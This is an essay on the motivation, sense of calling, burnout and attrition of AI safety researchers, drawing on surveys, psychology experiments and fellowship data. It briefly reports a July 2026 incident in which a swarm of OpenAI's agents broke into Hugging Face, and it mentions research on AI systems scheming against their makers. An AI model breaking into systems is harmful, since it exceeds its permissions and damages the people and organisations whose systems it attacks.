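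A third participant replied that the obligation is specific and consists of two thoughts, that the world will still burn and that you are not good enough. Someone who believes the world will burn can't spend a day with their family without feeling they have betrayed the future. If they also believe they will never be as good as Eliezer Yudkowsky or Nick Bostrom, they feel they are only distracting the researchers who matter. They can neither stop working nor feel useful, and the participant thought this could end in a psychotic break.

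The reply describes the trap well, but the person caught in it is mistaken. Even if preventing a catastrophe matters more than anything else, suffering more doesn't necessarily do more to prevent it. Other things also still have meaning, since a child who gets a good teacher this year has a better year whatever happens later.

People who aren't excited by their work can still be in the right job. Michelle Hutchinson feels little pull towards the long-run future, but her motivation is still autonomous because she endorses the work. Someone in the trap, by contrast, works to avoid feeling worthless. To see which case is closer to their own, people can imagine a better-qualified colleague offering to take over their project. An excited researcher would be sorry to lose it, and someone who mainly values the result would be pleased. A person in the trap might feel relieved, then guilty about it.

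### Holding an identity lightly

Greenberg thinks people should hold their views on these subjects "a little bit lightly", because very clever people disagree despite having studied them just as much. He recommends *The Scout Mindset*, in which Julia Galef compares people trying to see what is true to scouts and people defending their side to soldiers. He says it helps people to check whether they are being a scout or a soldier before they argue with someone.

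Galef also advises people to hold their identities lightly, treating a label as a description that applies only as long as they agree with what it stands for. Otherwise they take an argument against the belief as an attack on themselves and defend the belief accordingly. Transformer quotes researchers who fear that something like this already happens in studies of whether AI systems scheme against their makers. Most of these studies come from a small, close community of people who were already worried about AI and may therefore read too much into odd behaviour. The researchers compare this community with the scientists who, about 50 years ago, overestimated how much language apes had learned.

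Her advice seems to conflict with the protest research, in which people who identified more strongly with a movement did more for it. Someone who holds the label "AI safety researcher" very loosely might drop it after one bad month. But the correlation between identification and action was only 0.30, and some of it probably arises because acting strengthens identity. Invitations from friends may also be part of what keeps activists going. A researcher can keep going to her weekly meeting and writing drafts for a colleague who expects them without making her self-respect depend on a forecast.

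A strong identity also does less harm if it can survive a change of mind. People who see themselves as wanting the future to go well can revise their timelines, leave their employer or conclude that engineered diseases are the greater danger without losing that identity. But if their identity rests on being among the few who saw the catastrophe coming, they will lose a great deal if the evidence becomes more reassuring. Galef suggests taking pride in being a scout, so that admitting a mistake fits the identity.

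This won't help much if changing her mind would also mean losing her job, her house-share and most of her friends. Ada-Maaria asked and learned that she would keep her friends, but many people never ask. Respondents to Greenberg's survey advised newcomers to build relationships outside the field, which Greenberg values mainly as a break from talking about AI. These friendships also make it easier to change one's mind, because they don't depend on what either person thinks about AI.

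## Purpose and the sense of a calling

Purpose is what a person's work is for. It differs from enjoyment and from identity, which is who they think they are. If someone provably solved alignment, a researcher who cared only about preventing a catastrophe would celebrate and look for another job. A colleague who saw himself primarily as an AI safety researcher might feel lost, and one who loved the puzzles would miss them.

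A calling is work that feels like a purpose in life, beyond income or career. The idea has religious origins. Religious thinkers held that God gives each person certain talents and a place in the world of work where they can use them (Dobrow, Weisman and colleagues, *Calling and the Good Life*, 2023). Psychologists have studied secular versions since the 1990s.

### Jobs, careers and callings

Wrzesniewski, McCauley and colleagues (1997), in *Jobs, Careers, and Callings*, asked 196 employees at two workplaces, from clerks to professionals, to rate how closely they matched descriptions of three kinds of people. *Work Orientations and Economics* (Nikolova, 2025) reprints the descriptions. People with a job orientation work to pay for their lives outside work, and would do something else if they could afford to. People with a career orientation basically enjoy their work but are looking forward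 to a promotion. People with a calling love their work, consider it one of the most important parts of life, and think it makes the world a better place.

About a third of the employees fell into each group. The 24 administrative assistants among them split the same way, although they all did much the same work. We therefore can't infer much from the title "AI safety researcher" about whether someone has a calling. The office manager at a safety charity may have one, while a researcher there may mainly be waiting for a better post.

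The description of a calling combines purpose with taking work home and on holiday, mentioning it soon after meeting someone, and having made most of one's friends at work. Someone who is sure that her work matters but finds it dull and goes home at five would hardly recognise herself in this description.

Later researchers distinguished internally focused callings, which centre on passion and fulfilment, from externally focused ones, which centre on duty or a need in society. Dobrow and colleagues combined 201 studies, with about 186,000 participants, and found that people with either type of calling tended to have better lives by many measures. Callings were more strongly linked to meaning than to pleasure. Internally focused callings were associated with more pleasure, and externally focused ones with more meaning. These are associations, and a satisfying job could also make people feel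 called to it.

The usual arguments for AI safety appeal to a need in society, so they seem more likely to produce an externally focused calling. People with such a calling may find the work deeply meaningful and still not enjoy doing it day to day. In an earlier review, Jeffery Thompson and Stuart Bunderson suggested that an internal focus does more to keep people connected to their work, whether or not the work feels significant. If they are right, a researcher who wants to stay in the field should care about enjoying the daily tasks as well as about their purpose.

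Callings can also fade. Nikolova cites a seven-year study of amateur musicians in which even those who began with a strong calling tended to lose some of it. In another study, most of the Chinese students began with a strong calling that weakened as they moved from university to work. A student who feels called to AI safety should probably expect something similar, and a later weakening doesn't necessarily mean the original feeling was false.

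Someone who is convinced by the arguments but feels no calling may want to wait for one. Berg, Grant and Johnson (2010) cite research in which people searching for a calling also tended to feel uncomfortable, indecisive and confused about their identity. They add that people who have a calling but can't pursue it may become frustrated or regretful. This is a danger for applicants rejected by every safety organisation.

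### The callers who met a student

The best-known experiments on purpose took place in a university call centre, where staff phoned former students to ask for donations, which partly paid for scholarships. The staff often heard "no" and never met the scholarship students.

In *Impact and the art of motivation maintenance* (Grant, Campbell and colleagues, 2007), 17 callers met one of these students. They read his letter about what the scholarship had done for him, then spent five minutes asking him about his classes and plans. Another 12 callers read the letter and discussed it among themselves, and 10 did neither. The table compares each group's average in a week before the visit with its average in a week one month after it.

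| What the callers did | Phone time before | Phone time after | Donations before | Donations after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the letter and met the student | 108 minutes | 261 minutes | $186 | $503 |
| Read the letter only | 143 minutes | 147 minutes | $252 | $254 |
| Neither | 120 minutes | 179 minutes | $232 | $261 |

This is a remarkable effect for ten minutes, but the groups were tiny. The test of whether the letter alone changed phone time used data from only eight callers, so it can't show that letters have no effect. Assignment also wasn't fully random, because the student met whoever was on shift when he was free.

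Grant (2013) reports an even larger gain from another study. After 23 callers met a scholarship student, the average amount raised per caller rose from $411 to $2,083, an extra $38,451 in total in one week. Callers in a comparison group showed no significant change. A few generous donors can greatly change the average for 23 people, so it would be unwise to expect a fivefold improvement elsewhere.

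Grant and colleagues ran a laboratory experiment to find out why such meetings help. They asked 30 students to edit job application letters by "Eric", who was played by another student. Participants who first chatted with Eric about courses, sport and the weather for about four minutes edited for 31 minutes on average, compared with 24 for the others. Those who had chatted with him also felt more strongly that they were helping him, which statistically explained much of the difference.

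In a further experiment with 122 students, Eric neither spoke nor smiled, and only some participants saw him. Some read that he needed a job to stay at university, while others read that he wanted spending money. The combination of seeing Eric and knowing that his need was serious kept people editing for longer, apparently because they came to care about him. A meeting may motivate people both by showing them that their work has an effect and by making them care about someone who benefits.

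### What the zookeepers gave up

Bunderson and Thompson (2009), in *The call of the wild*, interviewed American zookeepers and then surveyed keepers from 157 zoos in the United States and Canada. Many keepers described their work much as the Protestant reformers described a calling, as the place they were meant to fill. Keepers with a stronger sense of calling identified more with their occupation and found more meaning in it. They were also more likely to see the work as a moral duty, to sacrifice pay, comfort and personal time for it, and to hold their zoo to a higher standard.

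According to BYU, Thompson's university, zookeepers with a calling were more satisfied with their work, but the job also involved low salaries and physically demanding, dangerous tasks. Dobrow and colleagues suggest that people who see their work as a moral duty can set themselves an ideal they can't reach. Because falling short hurts, they may work longer for less money or become extremely critical of their employer.

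A survey can't show that a calling makes people accept bad conditions, because zookeepers without one may simply leave for better-paid jobs. Either way, a zoo ends up with staff it can underpay, and an AI safety charity easily could too. Matthew Khoriaty took a fellowship at a third of the salary he could have earned at Amazon. Someone considering such an offer can treat the lost pay as a donation to the employer and ask whether they would give that much if they worked elsewhere. They can ask the same about unpaid weekends. The answer may well be yes, but people often don't ask because the work feels like a duty.

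Holding an employer to high standards may be more useful at an AI company than at a zoo, since staff can notice risks that outsiders can't. But someone who judges every colleague as though humanity's survival depended on them will be disappointed by everyone.

### Two kinds of passion

The psychologist Robert Vallerand offers an explanation of why the same devotion sustains some people and exhausts others. He defines passion as a strong inclination toward an activity that a person loves, values and spends a lot of time on. In harmonious passion, which is close to autonomous motivation, the person has taken up the activity freely and can put it down when something else needs attention. In obsessive passion, the person feels unable to stop, often because their self-esteem or acceptance by others depends on the activity.

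Vallerand's theory predicts that harmonious passion protects people from burnout because they get satisfaction from their work and can recover from it. Obsessive passion should make burnout more likely because it makes work conflict with the rest of life and keeps people thinking about work when they should be resting. A study cited by Dobrow and colleagues fits part of this account. It found that people with very strong callings had trouble detaching from work in the evening, slept worse and had less energy the next morning.

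The number of hours someone works doesn't show which kind of passion they have. Two researchers may both spend Saturday on an experiment. If a friend suggests a walk, one goes and enjoys it, while the other refuses or spends the walk thinking about the experiment. Beliefs about AI risk could easily turn the first researcher into the second, because they provide a strong reason never to stop working.

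### Working for people who will never know

Grant had earlier noticed the problem of invisible beneficiaries among the editors of a series of travel guides, who rarely met readers and lost sight of what their books did for them. He says software developers, scientists and engineers are often in the same position. The problem is worse for AI safety researchers, because a travel editor could find a reader, but nobody can say who would have died in a disaster that AI safety work prevented.

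Organisations in other fields use the people they help to motivate staff. DaVita, which runs kidney dialysis centres, shows its staff videos of patients and their families. SonoSite, which makes ultrasound equipment, has invited army captains to describe how the equipment saved soldiers' lives. Grant and Hofmann (2011) proposed that messages about purpose generally work better coming from such people than from leaders. Talk about the purpose of AI safety comes almost entirely from leaders, researchers and writers. If the proposal is correct, even very good speeches from them will motivate people less than the scholarship student did.

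People in AI safety have found various substitutes. Kat Woods is excited by the scale of what AI could change, and she also feels awe at the thought of helping to build something better than humans. She imagines a superintelligence with human virtues but no human vices, benevolent and impartial in a way no person can be, and she wants "something that good to exist."

One of her readers called this "kind of scary religious talk" and said it sounded like worshipping a god and trying to summon it. The idea of a calling comes from religion and has presumably inspired plenty of good nursing, so the resemblance is not an objection in itself. A better reason for concern is that awe inclines people towards building a superintelligence. An engineer racing to make AI more powerful can feel the same awe, and someone who longs to see a superintelligence may be slow to conclude that nobody should build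 one yet. Awe is a much better motive for alignment research than for campaigning for a pause.

Other people draw purpose from the hope of a long human future. One supporter of an AI pause took this hope from *The Precipice*, Toby Ord's book about existential risk. This person wanted humanity to survive so that it could understand the universe and find out whether it has some destiny to fulfil. Then they began to worry that a more intelligent species might be better at understanding the universe, and they were not sure that feelings and consciousness made humans more valuable.

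This person found a reason to continue. A superintelligence will seek the truth only if its makers can give it that goal, and nobody yet knows how to do that, so safety work matters whether or not humans have any special value. The argument is sound, but it supports a much smaller purpose than the original hope, because it is compatible with a future without people if the machines are curious enough. The trouble began when this person valued humanity only as a means to something else. Anyone who also wants their grandchildren to live, whether or not the grandchildren discover anything, has a purpose that doesn't depend on humans being better than machines at physics.

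Care for particular people is the substitute closest to what Grant tested. The callers met only one of many students, and that was enough to motivate them. A researcher can keep a photograph of her niece on her desk for the same reason, and the experiments with Eric suggest that attachment can help even when the person says nothing about the work. But meeting the student also showed the callers that donations paid for scholarships. The photograph can remind the researcher who might benefit from her work, but it can't show her that she is helping, because her niece is alive whether or not the research is any good.

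She needs evidence of that from somebody who uses her work. If she builds tests for dangerous behaviour in AI models, she could invite an engineer who runs them to spend ten minutes describing the results. Someone who writes policy reports could meet a legislator's assistant who has read one. A satisfied user doesn't prove that the world is safer. The call centre experiments suggest that the visit could still be worth the time, although the callers' work was different, with a simple task and a result they could count in dollars.

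### One purpose among other values

A person with a strong purpose still wants other things, such as children, friends, music or a house with a garden. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Luisa Rodriguez described two views of this. On the demanding view, impact matters most, so people should organise their lives around it and need a justification for keeping anything for themselves. On the other view, people have several real values and none automatically comes first.

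Spencer Greenberg takes the second view and calls his version "valuism". He asks people to work out what they value for its own sake. A car doesn't count, because people want it for the freedom or status it brings, but time with a sister probably does. They should then look for a balance among these values that feels right. He thinks the strength of each value depends partly on how much a person has neglected it, so if someone gives everything to the mission, their neglected values will keep growing stronger. He believes this is one cause of burnout.

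The claim is plausible and resembles Vallerand's account of obsessive passion, but Greenberg offers it as his own opinion and cites no test of it. Many respondents to his survey advised newcomers to aim for a sustainable pace, and warned that people who concentrate on sacrifice tend to swing between frantic work and collapse. Their testimony is useful because they know the field, but it doesn't compare people who neglected their other values with people who didn't. The zookeepers with the strongest callings also complicate his claim, because they gave up more than their colleagues and were reportedly more satisfied. Some people may be able to neglect a great deal if the work gives them enough of what they value.

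The demanding view is a moral claim, so no survey can establish or refute it. Greenberg rejects it partly because he thinks the word "should" means nothing unless it refers to some goal or value that a person has, though he acknowledges that many philosophers disagree. But anyone who accepts it still needs to know which way of living has the most impact, and evidence matters for that question. Suppose a researcher can work 60 hours a week for two years before she burns out and leaves, or 45 hours a week for ten years. If each hour is equally productive, she gets more done in total at the slower pace after two years and eight months, and nearly four times as much by the end of the ten years.

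So even on the demanding view, someone who expects her work to matter for a decade should take evenings off. On that view, someone who thinks everything will be settled within two years should keep the faster pace, because by then it is a third ahead. Here the two views conflict, because Greenberg would still want her to see her sister, while the demanding view implies that she should wait. She should be very sure of her forecast before she decides to wait, since her sister may not be available later and many confident forecasts about AI have been wrong.

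Rodriguez notes that some people distrust talk of sustainability because it lets them do what they already wanted to do. She replies that a holiday can be both pleasant and good for the work. Greenberg sees more danger in requiring every pleasure to serve the mission, because people who have to justify their friendships by their effect on productivity will find a way to do it and will end up deceiving themselves about why they have friends.

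Valuism has its own weakness. If people feel a stronger pull toward values they have neglected, the strength of the pull is a poor measure of how much a value matters. A hungry person thinks about lunch more than about their children, but that doesn't mean they care about lunch more. Someone who has worked for three months without a break may feel certain that they never cared about AI safety. They should probably take a break before deciding whether that's true.

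Greenberg settles a particular conflict by changing its details until the answer is obvious and then moving back toward the real case, a method that doesn't depend on how strong a feeling is at one moment. He gives the example of a friend who has written a terrible play and hopes for praise. To weigh honesty against kindness, he supposes that the truth would leave the friend unable to function for a month. A researcher whose brother's wedding falls in the week of a deadline can use the same method. She would miss the wedding to stop a disaster that only she could prevent, but not to tidy up a spreadsheet. If the deadline is for a workshop paper that she could submit again in the spring, she should go to the wedding.

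## Strain, burnout and leaving the field

Most people who work on AI safety and similar problems seem to find the work psychologically hard, and many have thought about stopping. The main evidence is the 2026 survey by Spencer Greenberg's team.

### The 2026 survey

The team surveyed people working on existential risks (including AI), animal welfare and building the effective altruism community. According to 80,000 Hours, the number of people who answered each question varied from 60 to 110 because some questions were optional and some people dropped out partway. Rodriguez (2026) puts the sample at about 80. Most respondents were aged 25 to 45 and had worked in their field for less than ten years. Respondents chose the challenges they faced from a list.

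| Challenge | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Trouble switching off from work | 68% |
| Impostor syndrome (a secret fear of not being good enough for the job) | 60% |
| Burnout | 59% |
| Guilt | 56% |
| Anxiety or worry | 54% |
| Loneliness or isolation | 32% |
| Hopelessness or depression | 29% |
| Relationship difficulties | 28% |
| Fear of death (their own or other people's) | 22% |

The median respondent chose six challenges. Of the respondents, 52% said the challenges hurt their effectiveness or productivity at least moderately, and 45% had at least considered cutting back or leaving. Yet very few appeared to have major depression or generalised anxiety disorder. Rodriguez was surprised that so many people without these illnesses had thought of leaving. Greenberg replied that people can struggle a great deal without either.

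Many office workers would recognize the most common complaints. Fear of death was the least common of the reported difficulties, and only about 9% of respondents mentioned it when describing their difficulties in their own words. But the size of the problem can make it hard to stop working. One respondent wrote that they almost never think "I did enough today" because the need is effectively unlimited.

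With about 80 respondents, chance alone could move most of these figures by ten percentage points, so impostor syndrome may be more common than trouble switching off. People also chose whether to respond, and if those with burnout were twice as likely to answer as everyone else, the true rate would be about 42%, not 59%. On the other hand, the survey missed people who had already left the field. If 15 of every 100 people who entered had burned out and left, and 59% of the rest had some experience of burnout, the rate among all who entered would be about 65%.

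Burnout in the strict sense is lasting exhaustion, detachment and a sense of ineffectiveness caused by work. Greenberg's figure covers anyone who reported some experience of burnout, which he says can range from losing motivation to being too stressed to function. The published figures also combine people concerned about AI with people concerned about factory farming, and they include no comparison group from other occupations.

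The survey is also slightly out of date, and its results might be worse if it were run now. In July 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. According to one person in the field, some colleagues have since begun to say they are in the endgame.

### Catastrophe or ordinary work stress

One AI safety worker posted the survey's figures on a forum and called for better mental health support. A reader asked whether AI safety is unusually hard on people. The reader had used a chatbot to find figures for early-career academics, and many looked similar. In a survey of 7,600 postdocs by the journal *Nature*, 51% had considered leaving because of work-related mental health concerns. In an Australian study of 302 doctoral students, 42% often had impostor thoughts. In another *Nature* survey, 49% of doctoral students described a culture of long hours at their university,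 sometimes including work through the night.

People in AI safety may suffer because they work long hours, compete for status and don't know whether they will have a job next year. The reader thought they might prefer to blame the heavy moral burden they carry, which is a more flattering explanation. If working conditions are the cause, the field could copy what has worked in universities, which have studied these problems for much longer.

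Someone else replied that early academic careers are notorious for poor mental health, so it is hardly reassuring that AI safety matches them. Junior academics also face low pay, a surplus of PhDs and no job security. If AI safety is well funded and produces the same distress without those pressures, something else must be causing it. Universities have also known about their mental health crisis for decades and have not solved it.

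The figures aren't comparable enough to settle this. Academic estimates for anxiety ranged from 17% to 39%, so the result depends on which study one picks. The 17% figure comes from a meta-analysis of doctoral students that counted only clinically significant symptoms and found depression in 24%. Greenberg found very few clinical disorders, so his respondents may be in better health than doctoral students, although seriously ill people may be less likely to fill in a survey.

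Some people do find some causes more distressing than others. Another commenter had worked on poverty and animal welfare without much distress, but said that trying to help with AI safety gave them a visceral sense of the world's failure to put its resources where they matter. They also suspected they had been better at shutting out their feelings about the earlier causes.

### Short posts and many applicants

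Many AI safety jobs are not reasonably secure, although the reply about academia assumes they are. MATS (2026), a non-profit that trains AI safety researchers, offers a ten-week autumn fellowship that pays $5,000 a month. For its summer round, it received about 2,200 applications and made about 120 offers. One participant in the dispute cited a projection that fellowships across the field would offer 2,000 to 2,500 research places in 2026. The field may employ only a few thousand people, so temporary posts are a large part of it.

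Fellows' prospects after the programme can be uncertain. In 2024, 36 people continued their research in a four-month extension, for which they generally had to find their own funding. About five months after the extension ended, MATS heard from 18 of them. Six were doing independent research, four were working on doctorates and three had no job. The report gives the share at established safety organisations as 6% in one place and about 17% in another, which means either one person or three. With so few respondents, one more person finding a job would have cut the unemployment rate from 17% to 11%.

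Near the end of the extension, MATS had also asked about career plans, and 16 people replied. At least 60% worried about their technical experience and competition for a limited number of jobs. Between 30% and 50% raised funding and stability, or felt they were taking large risks to get into the field. Fewer mentioned work-life balance or wondered whether alignment was unsolvable. This fits the view that job insecurity causes much of the strain, but people asked about career plans will naturally talk about jobs.

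For *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Christopher Clay manually reviewed the profiles of 647 people from nine fellowships. He found that 21.5% had done another fellowship at some point, and 11.1% had done one afterwards. The share who had done another afterwards was 6.9% for MATS and 20.2% for ERA. Some people were still in their fellowships, so the eventual share is probably higher. Moving between fellowships may sometimes be good training, but it also means applying and waiting again.

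Applicants who never get in face the same strain without the pay. *AI Safety's Talent Pipeline* recounts how its writer spent six months "floundering" and applying to one fellowship after another without success. Another newcomer, in *I got into AI at the worst time possible*, wants more people to work on the problem but admits to also thinking, selfishly, "Oh, great. More competition." This person had spent a year telling themselves every day that they should have started sooner.

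### How many people stay

MATS tells applicants that about 80% of its alumni work directly in AI safety or security, though a separate MATS announcement limits this figure to people who graduated before 2025. The figure is still encouraging, but it can include people on their third temporary grant as well as people with permanent jobs. MATS also picks its fellows from a very large pool, so they may be more committed than other people in the field, or find work more easily.

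Most of the 123 respondents to the 2025 MATS alumni survey reported working at AI safety organisations. MATS warns that engaged and successful alumni were more likely to reply, and suggests treating the results as an upper bound.

No organisation seems to publish a retention rate for the whole field. In 2024, 80,000 Hours began collecting details from people who want to help reduce catastrophic risks from AI. It explained in *Fill out this census* that it had shared the results of an earlier, broader survey with more than 150 organisations and individuals who were hiring or looking for co-founders. It could probably use the newer records to estimate how many people have stable work, but people happy in permanent jobs have less reason to fill in a form that helps employers find them.

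People can stay in a job after they stop believing in the work, so a high retention rate wouldn't show that they still believe in it. In *David Matolcsi's Shortform*, Matolcsi describes losing faith in his research. After eight months, friends noticed that he changed the subject whenever they asked about it. He now thinks he should have quit then, but he stayed for another seven months. He blames this largely on cowardice, and adds that he was bad at coding and that few other places in AI safety would employ him as a mathematician. Better job prospects might have let him leave earlier.

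### What would separate the explanations

Researchers who survey burnout could also ask people about their contracts, hours and estimates of the risk from AI. Suppose 60% of people on short contracts were burned out, compared with 30% of people with permanent jobs, regardless of how likely they thought a catastrophe was. That would suggest job insecurity matters more than fear of AI. If burnout instead rose with people's estimates of the risk and hardly differed between contracts, facing catastrophe would be the better explanation. Neither pattern would prove a cause, because people who burn out may also lose permanent jobs or become more pessimistic.

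MATS could run a better test. It ranks its final applicants, makes offers to those at the top and puts others on a waiting list. The last applicants to get offers and the first to miss out are probably similar in ability and in what they believe about AI. If MATS measured strain in both groups before the decision and a year later, any gap that opened up would mostly be due to getting a place. The comparison would need several years of applicants, since few people are close to the cutoff in any one year.

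Researchers could help test the other explanation by surveying the same people every few months to see whether strain rises after an alarming incident like the one in July, even among people whose contracts haven't changed. They would also need to survey AI researchers who don't work on safety, since an incident might mean longer hours for everyone.

The strains of insecure funding and of believing that time is short may well add to each other. Someone who thinks humanity has five years to solve alignment may experience three months without funding as the loss of a twentieth of the time left. A historian between contracts has the same trouble paying rent but doesn't think the delay could cost lives.

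### Different reasons for leaving

Exhausted people may leave while still believing in the work. One respondent to Greenberg's survey swung between frantic work and being "deeply burnt out and procrastinating". Someone who quits during a low point might want to return after a few months' rest. If they don't return, the field loses knowledge that a newcomer may need years to acquire.

Others leave because they can't support themselves. In *I'm leaving AI alignment*, rmoehn (2020) describes spending four years trying to become an alignment researcher, with funding for nine months of 2019 and early 2020. rmoehn calls funding the main requirement because it makes everything else possible. The full title adds "you better stay", which suggests that rmoehn still cared about the problem.

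In *Why I am no longer thinking about/working on AI safety* (2024), Jack Koch says he left the field because his priorities changed. He believes people can end their own suffering completely, perhaps within five to ten years, using methods that have already worked for thousands. He thinks AI safety should come first only if dangerous AI is likely to arrive soon and more work is likely to make it safe. He doubts the problem will solve itself, so his decision depends mostly on how likely further work is to succeed. He concludes that ending his own suffering and then helping others do the same may prevent more suffering than working on AI safety.

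Koch's argument depends heavily on how reliable the methods are, since thousands of successes could come from ten thousand attempts or from many millions. It also depends on how many people he could help. Even a one-in-a-million cut in the chance of extinction would save 8,000 lives on average, which one teacher would struggle to match. Koch himself asks why someone couldn't pursue an end to suffering while keeping AI safety as a day job. But better pay or a long holiday would not address his reasons for leaving.

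People who resign in protest, as Jacob Coxon did from Anthropic, often have more conviction than before. A policy researcher who left OpenAI in late 2024, after almost three and a half years, gave a milder explanation. The company had dissolved its team on readiness for advanced AI, and the researcher thought they could pursue the mission of safe and beneficial AI more effectively from outside.

A public resignation letter doesn't always give every reason for leaving. An employee who has lost an argument about safety every month for two years may be both angry and exhausted, and will probably mention only the anger. A resignation can also have nothing to do with the dangers of AI. *Reflections on AISI*, for example, was written by someone who left the UK's AI Security Institute for family reasons and planned to start a non-profit for alignment research. An employer's staff turnover is therefore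 a poor measure of how many people give up on AI safety.

Someone thinking of leaving can ask what would make them stay. If the answer is three months off or a two-year contract, they probably still want to do the work. If they would leave even with both, they may have changed their mind about AI, their own research or their employer, and each of those changes would suggest a different next job.

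### What respondents said helped

Greenberg's team asked people what they had tried and what had helped most. Therapy, medication, and talking to friends and family stood out as most helpful among those who had tried them. These reports from people who know the work are useful, but they probably overstate how much the remedies helped. People tend to seek treatment when they feel worst, and many would have improved somewhat anyway.

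A therapist may also use the wrong technique. In cognitive behavioural therapy, an anxious patient may list the evidence for and against a worry, for example that a friend who hasn't replied to a text no longer likes them. The patient often feels better because the evidence for the worry is weak. Greenberg thinks this is unhelpful for people who have studied the evidence on AI for years and found it alarming, and that they need help living with the worry. He isn't a therapist who specialises in existential risk, and some people have examined the evidence less carefully than they think. But a therapist who begins by disputing the danger could easily lose a client.

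A shortage of therapists and coaches may not be the main obstacle to getting help. One coach said that a directory for effective altruists lists 80 providers. The coach had received perhaps a dozen enquiries from the community in nearly five years of coaching, not counting those at conferences. But the person who had posted the survey figures had not found the existing lists very useful when looking for a therapist. Non-disclosure agreements may discourage others from seeking help, because they may be unable to describe what is worrying them.

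Respondents also advised newcomers to act before they burn out. Greenberg names waking up stressed every day, sleeping badly and feeling a little less motivated as early signs. Acting can be as simple as telling a manager before the problem affects the work.

### News, fear and acceptance

Greenberg subscribes to a service that sends him one news story a day, and he often doesn't read it. People who work on AI may need more than that, but he thinks they too will find it easier to stop checking once they trust their sources not to miss anything important. A team could take turns following the news, with one person each week sending the others what they need to know.

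People also scroll through the news because they are tired. Greenberg says they often try to replace scrolling with something productive, which fails because they still need rest. He recommends something equally restful that they will be glad to have done, such as walking the dog or phoning a friend. These suggestions are easy to try, though nobody seems to have tested them on AI safety workers.

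David Burns noticed that patients resisted therapy when they thought the therapist wanted to remove an emotion altogether. Someone who thinks AI is dangerous may resist in the same way, because feeling no fear would seem like denying the danger. Burns's imaginary dial for fear lets them keep some of it and decide how much is useful. The dial offers no method for reducing the rest, so it works better as a way to begin treatment than as a treatment.

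Greenberg recommends acceptance to people who dwell on death or extinction. He means that they should stop insisting such a thing can't be happening, while still trying to prevent it. He imagines a patient who will probably die within a year but can improve her odds by doing everything right. She may skip treatment if she denies the danger, whereas admitting that she may die lets her take the treatment and spend less effort fighting off the thought.

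He thinks much of the distress comes from comparing reality with an outdated expectation. Someone who had $10,000 and lost $3,000 to a scam feels terrible, while someone who had $4,000 and received $3,000 is delighted, though both now have $7,000. Similarly, a person who still expects a long and ordinary future will feel every piece of bad news about AI as a fresh loss.

Acceptance can go too far. Someone who gets used to a 20% chance of catastrophe may stop looking for ways to reduce it to 15%, and may feel calmer because they have stopped looking. Their actions are therefore a better guide than their mood to whether acceptance is helping. It probably is if they are sleeping better and still sending drafts on time, but if they feel peaceful and have stopped applying for jobs, they may have given up.

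### Peer groups

Rethink Wellbeing runs small groups, led by trained peers instead of therapists, where people practise techniques from cognitive behavioural therapy. The groups are currently free to participants. The organisation's operations lead says that, judging by earlier groups of effective altruists, the programme could raise productivity by four to eight hours a week.

That would be 10% to 20% of a 40-hour week, which is a lot for a free programme. But this is the provider's own claim, and the operations lead did not mention a comparison group. People who join when they are struggling will often get more done a few months later even without help. The worker who had posted the survey figures asked an AI model how much output the field loses to mental health problems. It estimated 6% to 7%, or less than three hours per person per week, but the worker had only skimmed its calculations.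 Both figures could be right if the people who join are much worse off than average, but neither is reliable enough to base a budget on.

People in AI safety often live and work together, so a support group may include someone who will later decide on a member's grant application. A member might therefore hide the problem that brought them to the group. One commenter also warned that when the same people make up someone's research team, social life and mental health support, the arrangement starts to resemble a cult. Groups that mix people from different employers, or include people from outside AI safety, would reduce both risks.

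A commenter from another safety-critical industry described regular meetings where people from different companies worked through similar safety problems, within the limits of what they could share. The meetings were not meant as therapy, but the commenter no longer felt alone with a difficult problem. Such meetings might suit researchers who would never join a support group.

### Management and job security

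Good managers can prevent some of the strain. Many people in the 2024 extension said their research managers at MATS gave them emotional support and helped with deadlines and difficult conversations with mentors. Some junior researchers, though, didn't know how to use a manager, and MATS concluded that managers should sometimes offer more direct guidance. A new employee can also agree limits on hours and holidays before starting, when it is easier to think clearly. Colleagues then know what to expect, and the employee may feel less guilty about going home.

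None of this gives a person a job after the fellowship ends. MATS considers the lack of funding and of a professional environment a high risk to wellbeing. It planned to identify earlier which people were at risk of unemployment and help them make backup plans. That can help individuals, but coaching doesn't create more jobs, so when it helps one fellow get a job, another applicant may miss out.

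Funders could offer longer contracts. Someone who spends four weeks finding a new post after every twelve-week fellowship loses a quarter of their time to the search. With year-long posts and the same four-week search, they would lose about 7%. But a year-long post costs about as much as four fellowships, so fewer newcomers would get a chance to show what they can do. Short fellowships therefore make more sense for beginners than for researchers who have already done good work in two or three of them. Funders who can only afford short grants could at least tell recipients two months before the money runs out whether they will renew the grant.
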